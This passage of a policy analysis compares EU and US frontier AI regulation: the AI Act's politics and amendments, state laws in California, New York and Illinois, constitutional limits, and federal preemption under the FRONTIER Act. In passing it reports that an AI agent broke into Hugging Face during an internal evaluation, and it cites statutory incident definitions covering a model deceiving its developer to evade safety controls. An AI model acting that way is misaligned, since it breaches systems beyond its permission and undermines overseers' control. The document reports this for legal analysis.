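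Scharpf thought governments could escape deadlock if they treated a decision as a common problem to solve. Usually they bargain instead, and each tries to protect what it already has. Bargaining works badly when the costs of a good policy are definite but its benefits are spread out and uncertain, because nobody knows how much to compensate the losers. Safety rules for frontier AI fit this description, since Mistral could estimate what the rules would cost it but no government could say which disaster they would prevent.

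The AI Act avoided the trap partly because the rules did not require unanimity, which was Scharpf's second condition. He predicted that governments would seek unanimity even without such a requirement, and the ambassadors' unanimous vote fits that prediction. But France agreed only after losing the votes it needed to block the Act. If the rules had required unanimity, France could have held out for the code of conduct.

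The Parliament had also become much stronger. In 1988 Scharpf described its authority as limited and the Council as the center of power. Later treaties made the Parliament an equal partner in most lawmaking, so governments could no longer settle for whatever the most reluctant government would accept. Bertuzzi reports that the Parliament was united in demanding binding rules for the most powerful models. Belgium, which took over from Spain as chair of the Council in January 2024, refused to reopen the text because major changes might have lost the Parliament's support.

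This worked in favor of safety rules because the Parliament wanted them in 2023. It could just as easily have used its veto to block a strict rule that the governments supported. Its members might also have given in if France, Germany and Italy had been willing to let the whole Act fail. But those governments wanted most of the Act, and rejecting it over one chapter would have meant losing the rest.

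It probably also helped that few other governments had a company like Mistral to protect. Most could therefore support the duties with little harm to their own industries. If ten or fifteen countries had had frontier developers, blocking votes might have weakened the rules much more.

The Act also lets the Commission update one important rule, the 10^25 threshold, without a new law. A change takes effect unless the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments objects, so four governments that could block a new law could not stop it. If the Commission uses this power well, it can keep the threshold up to date even when governments disagree. But it could raise the threshold too far, and governments that wanted a stricter rule would need a qualified majority, or the Parliament, to stop it.

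### Less freedom after the vote

Member governments have a say before the EU adopts a law, but the law then limits what they can do on their own. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member country and prevails over conflicting national law. According to the first recital in its preamble, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act itself allows it. On the matters it covers, member states therefore cannot weaken the Act's rules, and they can add stricter ones only where it allows them.

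The Act does not cover national security, and it still lets countries adopt stricter rules to protect workers from their employers' use of AI and to limit remote biometric identification, such as police use of face recognition in public places. Italy passed its own AI law in 2025, which, among other things, made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. The limits on national rules are sometimes unclear. When the ambassadors approved the Act, Slovakia asked whether countries could regulate AI that people use outside their work, according to Bertuzzi.

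These exceptions would be little help to a government that wanted stricter safety tests for frontier models than the Act requires. The EU treaties let a country introduce stricter rules after the EU has set a common standard, but only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and the problem is specific to that country. A dangerous model available all over Europe would not be a problem specific to Denmark, for example, so the Danish government would have to persuade the Commission to act for everyone.

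National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, such as hiring software. But only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, fine the developer and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. A French regulator therefore can't use the Act to fine Mistral over its model, and a German one can't investigate OpenAI under these rules, even if it thinks the Commission is too slow.

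This central supervision is unusual for the EU. Scharpf noted that the Community relied entirely on member governments to carry out its policies. The Commission can supervise frontier AI directly because there are few developers. National governments still have some influence, partly because they send experts to work in the AI Office, which France offered to host. But advising a central regulator gives a government much less power than having its own, and if the AI Office makes a mistake, no national authority has the same powers to correct it.

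American states have no vote on federal legislation, but they can write and enforce their own frontier AI laws until Congress preempts them. EU countries must set up authorities to enforce the parts of the Act that the Commission does not, while the anti-commandeering rule protects American states from such a duty. If Congress barred stricter state rules, as the EU does for its members, American states would lose the power to add them without gaining the votes that European governments received in exchange.

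### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the AI Act. Its main aim was to postpone the duties on high-risk uses, most of which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Negotiators failed to agree in late April after 12 hours of talks (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026), but reached a deal on May 7.

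Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027. The amendments also ban some AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and clarify who enforces what, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). The Commission had wanted its AI Office alone to supervise most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, along with AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. That would have moved some work from national authorities to the Commission, which already had sole power to supervise the models themselves.

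The ambassadors approved the deal on May 13, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). The Parliament followed on June 16, voting 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Its members split partly by party and partly by country. In HowTheyVote.eu's roll call, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 62 of the 75 European Conservatives and Reformists who voted abstained. About 73% of the German members who voted supported the amendments, compared with 10% of the French. The Council of the EU adopted the amendments on June 29, according to its *Voting result* (2026), so any governments that voted no or abstained fell short of a blocking minority.

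The EU changed a major law about seven months after the Commission proposed the change, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of Scharpf's trap. The August deadline helped because, without a deal, duties would have taken effect that many governments thought companies were not ready for. But postponing duties that have not started is easier than tightening rules that companies already follow. If a model turned out to be more dangerous than the Act assumed and new duties were needed, no deadline would force a decision, and the developers' home governments could look for a fourth vote to block them.

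## State frontier AI laws and their effect beyond state borders

EU governments adopted one set of rules for frontier models and largely gave up the power to write stricter ones. American states still have that power, but New York and Illinois have mostly chosen to copy SB 53, the frontier AI law California enacted in September 2025. California, New York and Illinois have about 72 million residents, 21% of the country's population, but people in every state use the models these laws regulate.

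### One law in three versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with text "nearly verbatim" to California's SB 53, and legislators won only a few changes to strengthen it, according to City & State New York (2025). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, has no such ban. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

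California's *SB 53* (reprinted by GovBuddy, 2025), the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) share long identical passages and define catastrophic risk in the same way. All three require every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and to report critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

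Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework covering the same ten topics in each state. The framework explains how the company looks for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it prevents theft of its model weights, the numbers learned in training that someone would need to copy the model. Developers must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

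| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
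| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

All of these laws let each developer set its own limits on how dangerous a model may be, which it writes into its framework. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its framework or making misleading statements about it. A developer can change its limits as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

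Lawyers disagree about whether these laws amount to a patchwork. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) think SB 315 adds to one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls parts of the New York law "a marked departure" from California's, citing the 72-hour deadline. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same "core regulatory template" in all three states.

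A developer can obey all three laws at once, despite their differences, by publishing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring an auditor for Illinois. California allows up to 15 days, so a report within 72 hours also complies there. To meet the shorter deadline, the developer may have to report before it knows exactly what happened, but all three states let it amend the report later.

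Some compliance costs add up across states. New York and Illinois each require large developers to file a statement about their ownership and contacts, and charge them for the cost of administering the law. New York's new AI office, part of the state's financial regulator, can add reporting requirements. Three attorneys general might also interpret the same sentence differently. A developer that reported an incident to none of the states could owe up to $3 million in total for a first offense and $7 million for a later one. Those totals are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue and well below the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act.

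So far, the complaint that state laws create a patchwork is weak for frontier AI. It would become stronger if one state required something that another prohibited, or if a state set up its own licensing system for models. The three states have also prepared for a national rule. California and New York can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. Illinois would let developers satisfy its whole act by following federal rules, if those rules are at least as strict on reporting and audits.

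### Who audits the developers?

Illinois's main addition to the template is the yearly audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The developer has to show the auditor unredacted documents and then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The audit only has to determine whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass.

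On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, and from 2029 it will bar anyone not on it from auditing whether AI companies comply with state law. Auditors will not be allowed to check their own earlier work, or to assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matters at the audited company within the past year.

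SB 813 takes effect in January and sets up a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described them as able to assess whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance, an assessment the Illinois audit does not require. Developers have some reason to hire them because an audit can help reduce their liability for harm. On September 18, Newsom ordered the state to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year. Mondaq reports that his order also raises the possibility of placing these organizations inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government would verify.

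Illinois therefore requires audits but does not register auditors, and California does the reverse. One firm could probably meet both states' standards. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because they create a state-specific regime while national and international standards are still developing. Its objection is stronger than those of SB 53's critics, because states often refuse to recognize each other's professional licenses, which would cause problems if qualified auditors were scarce. OpenAI supported both laws but also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

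### How a state rule becomes a national one

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known account of how one state can raise standards elsewhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), he used California's limits on car exhaust as his main example. California adopted stricter limits than the rest of the country in the 1960s, Congress allowed it to keep them, and national standards later moved toward California's. Vogel called this the California effect, the opposite of a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules to attract business.

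A company that faces a strict rule in one large state can leave the state, make a separate version of its product for it, or follow the rule everywhere. It will follow the rule everywhere if two things are true:

1. The profit from selling in that state is greater than the cost of complying.
2. Applying the rule to customers elsewhere costs less than maintaining two versions.

Suppose a California rule requires equipment that adds $200 to the cost of a car. A company that sells two million cars a year outside California would pay $400 million a year to install it in all of them, so it might prefer to build two versions. Carmakers did this for years, selling one version in California and another in the other 49 states. Much of the California effect in cars therefore came from politicians elsewhere who copied California's rules, rather than from companies that applied them voluntarily.

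Frontier AI fits the second condition much better. If a developer spends $10 million testing a model for Californians, it has also tested the model for everyone else at no extra cost. Training a separate model for Texas with fewer precautions would be expensive and pointless. The first condition usually holds too, because few developers could afford to give up California's customers. But developers sometimes withhold models even from large markets. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release a new model in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable.

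It is hard to know how much SB 53 has changed what developers do, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the law's preamble acknowledges. If a company would have published its framework anyway, its publication is not evidence of the California effect. But under the law, the company can't quietly stop publishing its framework and can be penalized for not following it.

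State frontier AI laws also influence other legislatures. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the House draft of June 2026 closely followed the state laws and used California's 15-day deadline.

Copying another state's law does not always raise standards. New York's legislature had voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the governor replaced the ban with something weaker, with help from California's text. When one state acts first, others can copy a tested law, but governors and companies can also cite that law as a respectable reason to refuse anything stricter.

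### Which duties cross state lines

State laws have the most effect beyond state borders when they lead developers to change the model itself. If a developer finds in testing that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and fixes the problem, people in other states get the safer model too. Better protection against the theft of model weights also helps everyone. Frameworks and safety reports are useful outside the state as well, because anyone can read them online.

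The Illinois audit requirement will probably have effects beyond the state from 2028. An auditor can't sensibly check only the Illinois part of a company's safety work, and residents of every state will be able to read the published report. Illinois can have this influence without being home to a frontier developer, as long as it has enough customers that developers won't leave its market.

Incident reports mostly stay with the state that receives them. They are exempt from public records laws, and an official in Ohio has no right to see a report filed with California. California may share a report with the federal government but doesn't have to. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority could be in another state. For less urgent incidents, a state without its own law may have to wait for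 California's anonymized yearly summary.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may also be limited to employees in California. They are part of the state's labor code, so an engineer working in Texas for a company the law covers might not be able to rely on them. New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

Rules about how a chatbot treats its users are much easier to confine to one state. A company can check ages only for accounts in Utah, for example, or display a warning only in New York, without training another model. The California effect is therefore likely to be stronger for rules on catastrophic risk than for most other AI rules. This supports both sides of the argument over preemption, because frontier rules most need to be consistent across states, but developers can also follow a single standard by complying with the strictest state's rules.

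### Can Californians govern everyone else?

If a California rule delays a model or makes it refuse more requests, people in other states are affected too. About 88% of Americans live outside California and can't vote out the officials responsible. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier laws, so Republicans elsewhere have particular reason to object.

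Defenders of state laws reply that the other states remain free to legislate and that Congress can override California at any time. This reply should satisfy people in states that want more protection, since those states can pass stricter laws, but it does little for people in states that want less. If Texas declared that developers need not publish safety frameworks, California would still require them to. Only a federal law can relieve Texas of a California rule. Congress may be deadlocked even if most Americans want a change, so its silence is weak evidence that the country accepts SB 53.

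A better reply is that without SB 53, Texans would not govern frontier AI either. A few executives, many of them in California, would decide how much risk everyone runs, and Texans can't vote for them. SB 53 also takes very little from people in other states. They can still use the same models, and they get more information about them. The objection would be much stronger against a state law that banned a model or delayed it for a year, because people elsewhere would lose something valuable without having a say.

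Texas or Florida could also pass a law that influences AI beyond its borders, as California's can. A large conservative state could require developers to train models to avoid answers that its legislature considers ideological. If a separate version for that state cost too much, Californians would get the same model. People who welcome California's influence make a more convincing case for state power over frontier AI if they would accept that result, or can explain why safety rules should reach further than rules about opinions.

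### What the Constitution allows

The dormant Commerce Clause is a doctrine that lets federal courts strike down state laws for interfering with interstate commerce. Judges infer it from Congress's power to regulate that commerce, and apply it where Congress has not used the power. A law that discriminates against companies from other states is almost always invalid. A law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

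The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans selling pork in the state if the mother pigs lived in pens too small to turn around in. California eats about 13% of the country's pork but imports nearly all of it, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns were in other states. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule, because many ordinary state laws affect people in other states.

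The producers also lost their second claim, that the burden outweighed the benefits, but only by 5 to 4, and the five disagreed on why. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought judges could not compare farmers' costs with voters' moral objections to cruelty. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, although she thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan rejected the claim because they thought the producers had not plausibly described such a burden. Six of the nine justices still wanted courts to be able to weigh burdens against benefits in such cases.

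A frontier AI law is easier to defend than Proposition 12 in some respects. Proposition 12's supporters were mainly concerned about animals kept in cramped pens in other states, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill Californians. SB 53 also regulates an industry with a large presence in California, so the companies that bear its costs employ legislators' constituents and can lobby the legislature or threaten to move. Iowa farmers had much less influence in California. Publishing a framework also costs a developer far less than rebuilding barns costs a farmer.

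In other respects the AI law is harder to defend. Pork producers can use separate barns for the meat they sell in California, but a developer can't easily train a second model, so the burden extends to its whole business. The benefits are also uncertain, because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how much a framework would reduce the chance of one. A developer might also have a better chance than the pork producers of persuading Justice Barrett. She thought that money and moral objections could not be compared, but courts often put a dollar value on lives and property damage.

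SB 53 is also more open to legal challenge than New York's act, which covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 contains no clause limiting it to models developed or used in California, and some of its duties cover a company's internal use of a model. Proposition 12 applied only to pork sold in California, and in *Ross* the Court left open the possibility that a state may not directly regulate transactions that have no connection to it. A developer that trained a model in Texas and used it only there could make that argument against California. A California court might read a limit like New York's into SB 53, and the law provides that if a court rejects one application, the rest survives.

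A court would probably uphold the main duties in all three laws, because they do not discriminate against out-of-state companies and their costs are modest. A state ban on releasing a model would be harder to defend. In April 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made a dormant Commerce Clause claim against Colorado's AI Act, a broader law on uses of AI, but the state replaced that law in May, according to the National Law Review. Congress could settle the matter for frontier laws by expressly allowing them, since the doctrine applies only where Congress has not consented.

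### Suing under ordinary consumer law

States can also regulate AI companies without passing an AI law. Every state has a consumer protection statute that bans deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can usually ask a court for penalties and an order to stop. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026). The attorneys general accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in danger. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

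Suits like these can produce a national rule through a settlement. In 1998, after a national tobacco bill had failed in the Senate, 46 states settled with the largest cigarette companies, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using cartoon characters in advertisements. If OpenAI settled with the eight states, it might decide to change ChatGPT for everyone. The democratic objection applies more strongly to such a settlement than to SB 53, because no legislature would have voted on the terms.

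If the cases don't settle, eight courts could reach different conclusions about the same product. Developers have more reason to fear this patchwork than the one created by the frontier laws, because they can read a statute in advance but can't know what a judge will order. They have some constitutional protection, since the Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful in other states. Each attorney general will therefore have to focus on what happened to residents of their own state.

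Consumer law is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A suit usually comes after someone has been hurt, and the victims of an attack on the power grid might never have used the model or seen an advertisement for it. A company can also protect itself from claims of deception by promising less.

The frontier laws make that last tactic harder, because they require large developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risk. An attorney general in a state with no frontier law could try to use a false statement in a published framework as evidence of deception, though the statement would probably have to matter to consumers. Such a claim might also survive a federal statute that displaced SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the House draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws on model development but not laws of general applicability.

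## What a federal statute could take from the states

A consumer lawsuit against an AI company would probably survive a new federal AI statute, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois might not. Members of Congress have tried several times since May 2025 to displace state AI laws. Early proposals included no federal safety duties to replace the state rules. More recent ones would create such duties while taking away some of the states' power.

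### How each attempt failed

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of a large budget bill. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who led its supporters in the Senate, argued that fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back in competing with China. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but four of the 53 Republican senators could defeat the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it.

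State officials of both parties objected. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then changed her mind and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate struck it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. The count exaggerates how many senators had opposed the idea, because supporters, including Cruz, had nothing to gain by voting for the moratorium once it was clear that it would lose.

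Republican leaders tried again that autumn to put preemption in the annual defense bill. Democrats and some Republicans objected, and negotiators left it out of the final text. Tech Times counts this as the second failed attempt. Trump turned to an executive order in December.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted a more uniform national policy and thought it would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while states could still regulate what happened once a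 model was in use, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). This ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, as would the federal transparency and audit duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The draft would have preempted more than state laws on frontier AI. Trahan's office said it would also preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the preemption. House Democrats who lead on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive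 dialogue".

The 203 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress on June 16 warned more specifically that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Their fear was reasonable, because building a model is often hard to separate from using it. If a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm, for example, the rule applies when people use the chatbot, but the developer may have to retrain the model to comply. A company could then claim that the state was regulating development.

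In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but thinks its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good overall. The sponsors did narrow the preemption clause.

The draft was split into separate bills rather than introduced as a single bill, which would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two members from each party.

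*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Trahan wanted to protect the public while giving developers "a single, clear national standard". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted to avoid a patchwork of fifty states. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but thought Congress needed one that could pass.

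The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which can stop a bill by not voting on it. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, also led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office. By early December the House had not voted. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead with her rewritten version without Obernolte. Bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends on January 3, so somebody will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in any case.

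### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- risk transparency, which covers what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them
- outside auditing, which also covers any certification or approval that a state demands before a developer may train or release a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk
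- incident reporting, which covers reports to any government about safety or security incidents

This is much narrower than the June draft. California could keep its law on training-data summaries, for example, because that law is not about catastrophic risk. States could also still protect employees who report dangers, because section 9 covers disclosures by a developer and not by its staff. SB 53's whistleblower protections would therefore probably survive, though much of the rest of that law could be preempted.

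However, section 9 has no expiry date and would last until Congress repealed it. Some coverage mistakenly repeats the three-year limit from the draft. Keith, for instance, reports that at the December debate the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November outline |
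|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically on developing AI models | New duties on developers in three areas | Laws in those areas that protect people less than the federal rules |
| When preemption ends | After three years, unless Congress renews it | Never | No bill text yet |
| When federal duties end | Transparency and audit duties end after three years, unless renewed | Never | No bill text yet |

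### What counts as a new obligation?

The bill does not define "new". The word could refer to when a state adopted the obligation. California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws before the bill was introduced, so on this reading it would leave those laws in place and preempt only later additions. But "new" could also mean additional to what federal law requires, in which case even a state obligation older than the federal act could be new.

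The sponsors seem to have meant to displace the existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples. The clause also stops states from enforcing requirements, not just adopting them, which would be odd if it left every existing law in place. This wording isn't conclusive, because "enforce" would still apply to a law that a state adopted later in defiance of the ban.

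A developer trying to escape SB 53 would rely on the summary, and California would rely on the text. California has the better argument about the word itself. When someone promises not to impose new taxes, people don't expect the old ones to disappear. But many judges would also consider what the sponsors intended. The presumption against preemption might not help California either, because in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause.

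Even if courts interpret "new" by date, some state duties would be hard to classify. The Illinois audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, so if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, a developer could argue that the requirement was new. If California amended SB 53 to shorten its reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, a court would have to decide whether the amendment created a new obligation or adjusted an old one. Adding a phrase such as "adopted before or after the date of enactment" to section 9 would settle most of these questions.

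The other reading could leave a temporary gap. The bill has no general starting date, so section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish the federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. If section 9 displaced SB 53 immediately, California could not enforce its framework duty during that year, and no federal duty would replace it. Developers would probably leave their frameworks online, but the state could no longer penalize developers who broke them. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

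### Four state laws under section 9

The clause's effect depends on the kind of state law. Each example below is a law that a state enacts or applies after Congress has passed the bill as introduced.

| State law | Effect of section 9 |
|---|---|
| Large developers must publish a safety framework | Displaced |
| A small developer must report security incidents | Probably displaced, with no federal duty in its place |
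| Developers may not release a model above a stated level of risk | Probably not displaced by section 9, but open to other challenges |
| Anyone who carelessly injures someone must pay compensation | Not displaced, though a court might find a conflict in some cases |

A duty to publish a framework is the easiest case, because it clearly falls within risk transparency. If Ohio adopted one in 2028, it would be new on any reading. Ohio could copy the federal duty word for word and argue that developers already owed it, but that argument would probably fail because they would then owe it under a second law with its own penalties.

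Ohio might instead get a framework through its purchasing. Section 9 leaves states free to set requirements for the AI systems they buy, so Ohio could refuse to buy from developers who didn't publish one. This would influence only companies that wanted the state's business. A company could also object that Ohio was using its purchases to regulate models the state had no plan to buy.

The gap in incident reporting is more worrying. Suppose someone steals the weights of a biology model that a start-up trained with far less than 10^26 operations. The federal duty to report incidents applies only to frontier models, so the start-up would not have to tell the Commerce Department. But the incident-reporting area in section 9 covers incidents involving "an AI model", and the bill defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns one. A state therefore probably couldn't require a report either.

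This looks like a drafting mistake. The areas on transparency and auditing also mention AI models in general, but they are about "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. The incident-reporting area doesn't rely on that definition, though its heading includes the words "Frontier AI", and a state could ask a court to read the text as covering only frontier models. General laws on data breaches would survive because they don't target AI developers, but they might not cover the theft of model weights, which need not expose anyone's personal data.

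A ban on releasing very dangerous models, such as the one in New York's original bill, seems to fall outside section 9 because it does not require a disclosure, an audit or a report. But the state could not require a developer to prove in advance that its model was safe, since the auditing area covers approvals. The state would have to sue after the release, or just before it, using evidence from whistleblowers or published reports.

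Oddly, Section 9 would stop a state from asking for a safety document but might let it ban the model altogether. The sponsors probably wanted to preempt state law only on the subjects the bill regulates, and the bill does not ban models above a fixed level of risk. A developer could still argue that the ban obstructed federal policy, because the federal bill weighs a model's risks against its benefits and the state ban might not account for the benefits. A similar argument succeeded in *Geier*, the airbag case. The developer could also challenge the ban under the dormant Commerce Clause.

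Ordinary negligence law is the least likely of the four to be preempted. Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. If a model contributed to someone's death, the family could sue the developer in state court. The developer might argue that a jury should not be allowed to find it negligent because a federally licensed assessor had found its safeguards adequate. *Geier* shows that a savings clause does not rule out this kind of defense, but an assessor's approval of one developer's safeguards is much weaker evidence of federal policy than the regulators' decision in that case.

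A different part of the bill does take away some negligence claims. Section 5 makes licensed assessors immune from suit under federal and state law for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries that an assessor caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove in federal court by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor that carelessly approved a dangerous model would owe the victims nothing. Firms may be unwilling to assess models without this immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt any of them. But the threat of losing their license would then have to be assessors' main incentive to be careful.

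### Which law is more protective?

Trahan's outline of November 19 would replace section 9's ban with what she calls "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast, state laws that protect people more than the federal rules would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. This rule is simple to apply when state and federal laws differ on a single measure. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, a state could require them within 24 hours, but a state law that allowed 15 days would be preempted.

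Many laws are stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose Congress combined Trahan's floor with the FRONTIER Act's existing duties. SB 53 and the federal act would then disagree about which companies count as large:

- One developer has $600 million in yearly revenue and spends $300 million a year on AI development. California requires it to publish a framework. The federal act does not, because the developer has spent less than $1 billion over three years.
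- Another has only $20 million in yearly revenue but has spent $2 billion on AI over three years. The federal act requires it to publish a framework, and California does not.

The laws also differ on which incidents require a report. The federal bill covers any loss of control, even if nobody is injured. In July, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The federal bill would probably have required a report of the breach, but California's rule on loss of control would have required one only if the breach had injured someone.

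A judge who had to compare the two laws as a whole would have no sensible way to weigh California's wider coverage of high-revenue companies against the federal act's wider definition of an incident. If the judge decided SB 53 was weaker overall, the developer with $600 million in revenue would no longer have to publish a framework under either law.

Comparing the laws one duty at a time works better. California's framework duty would still apply to that developer, the federal duty would apply to the heavy spender, and the federal rule on incidents would apply to both. The federal privacy rules for medical records similarly keep individual state provisions that are more stringent.

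But even two versions of a single duty can be impossible to rank. Suppose a state required developers to publish the full results of tests for dangerous abilities, while federal law let them redact details for public safety. Publishing everything would let outside researchers find mistakes in the tests, but it might also show criminals which safeguards don't work. Security experts could reasonably disagree about which rule protected people more, and a judge would have no obvious way to settle the question.

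Courts would decide these questions unless Congress chose someone else. A developer could ask a federal court to declare a state law invalid, or refuse to comply and raise preemption as a defense when the state sued. Either could take years, and courts in different places might disagree. Under the federal law on electronic fund transfers, a federal agency can decide whether a state law gives consumers greater protection. Giving the Commerce Department this role for AI would produce faster answers, but it would let an administration that disliked state AI laws void many of them without a new vote in Congress.

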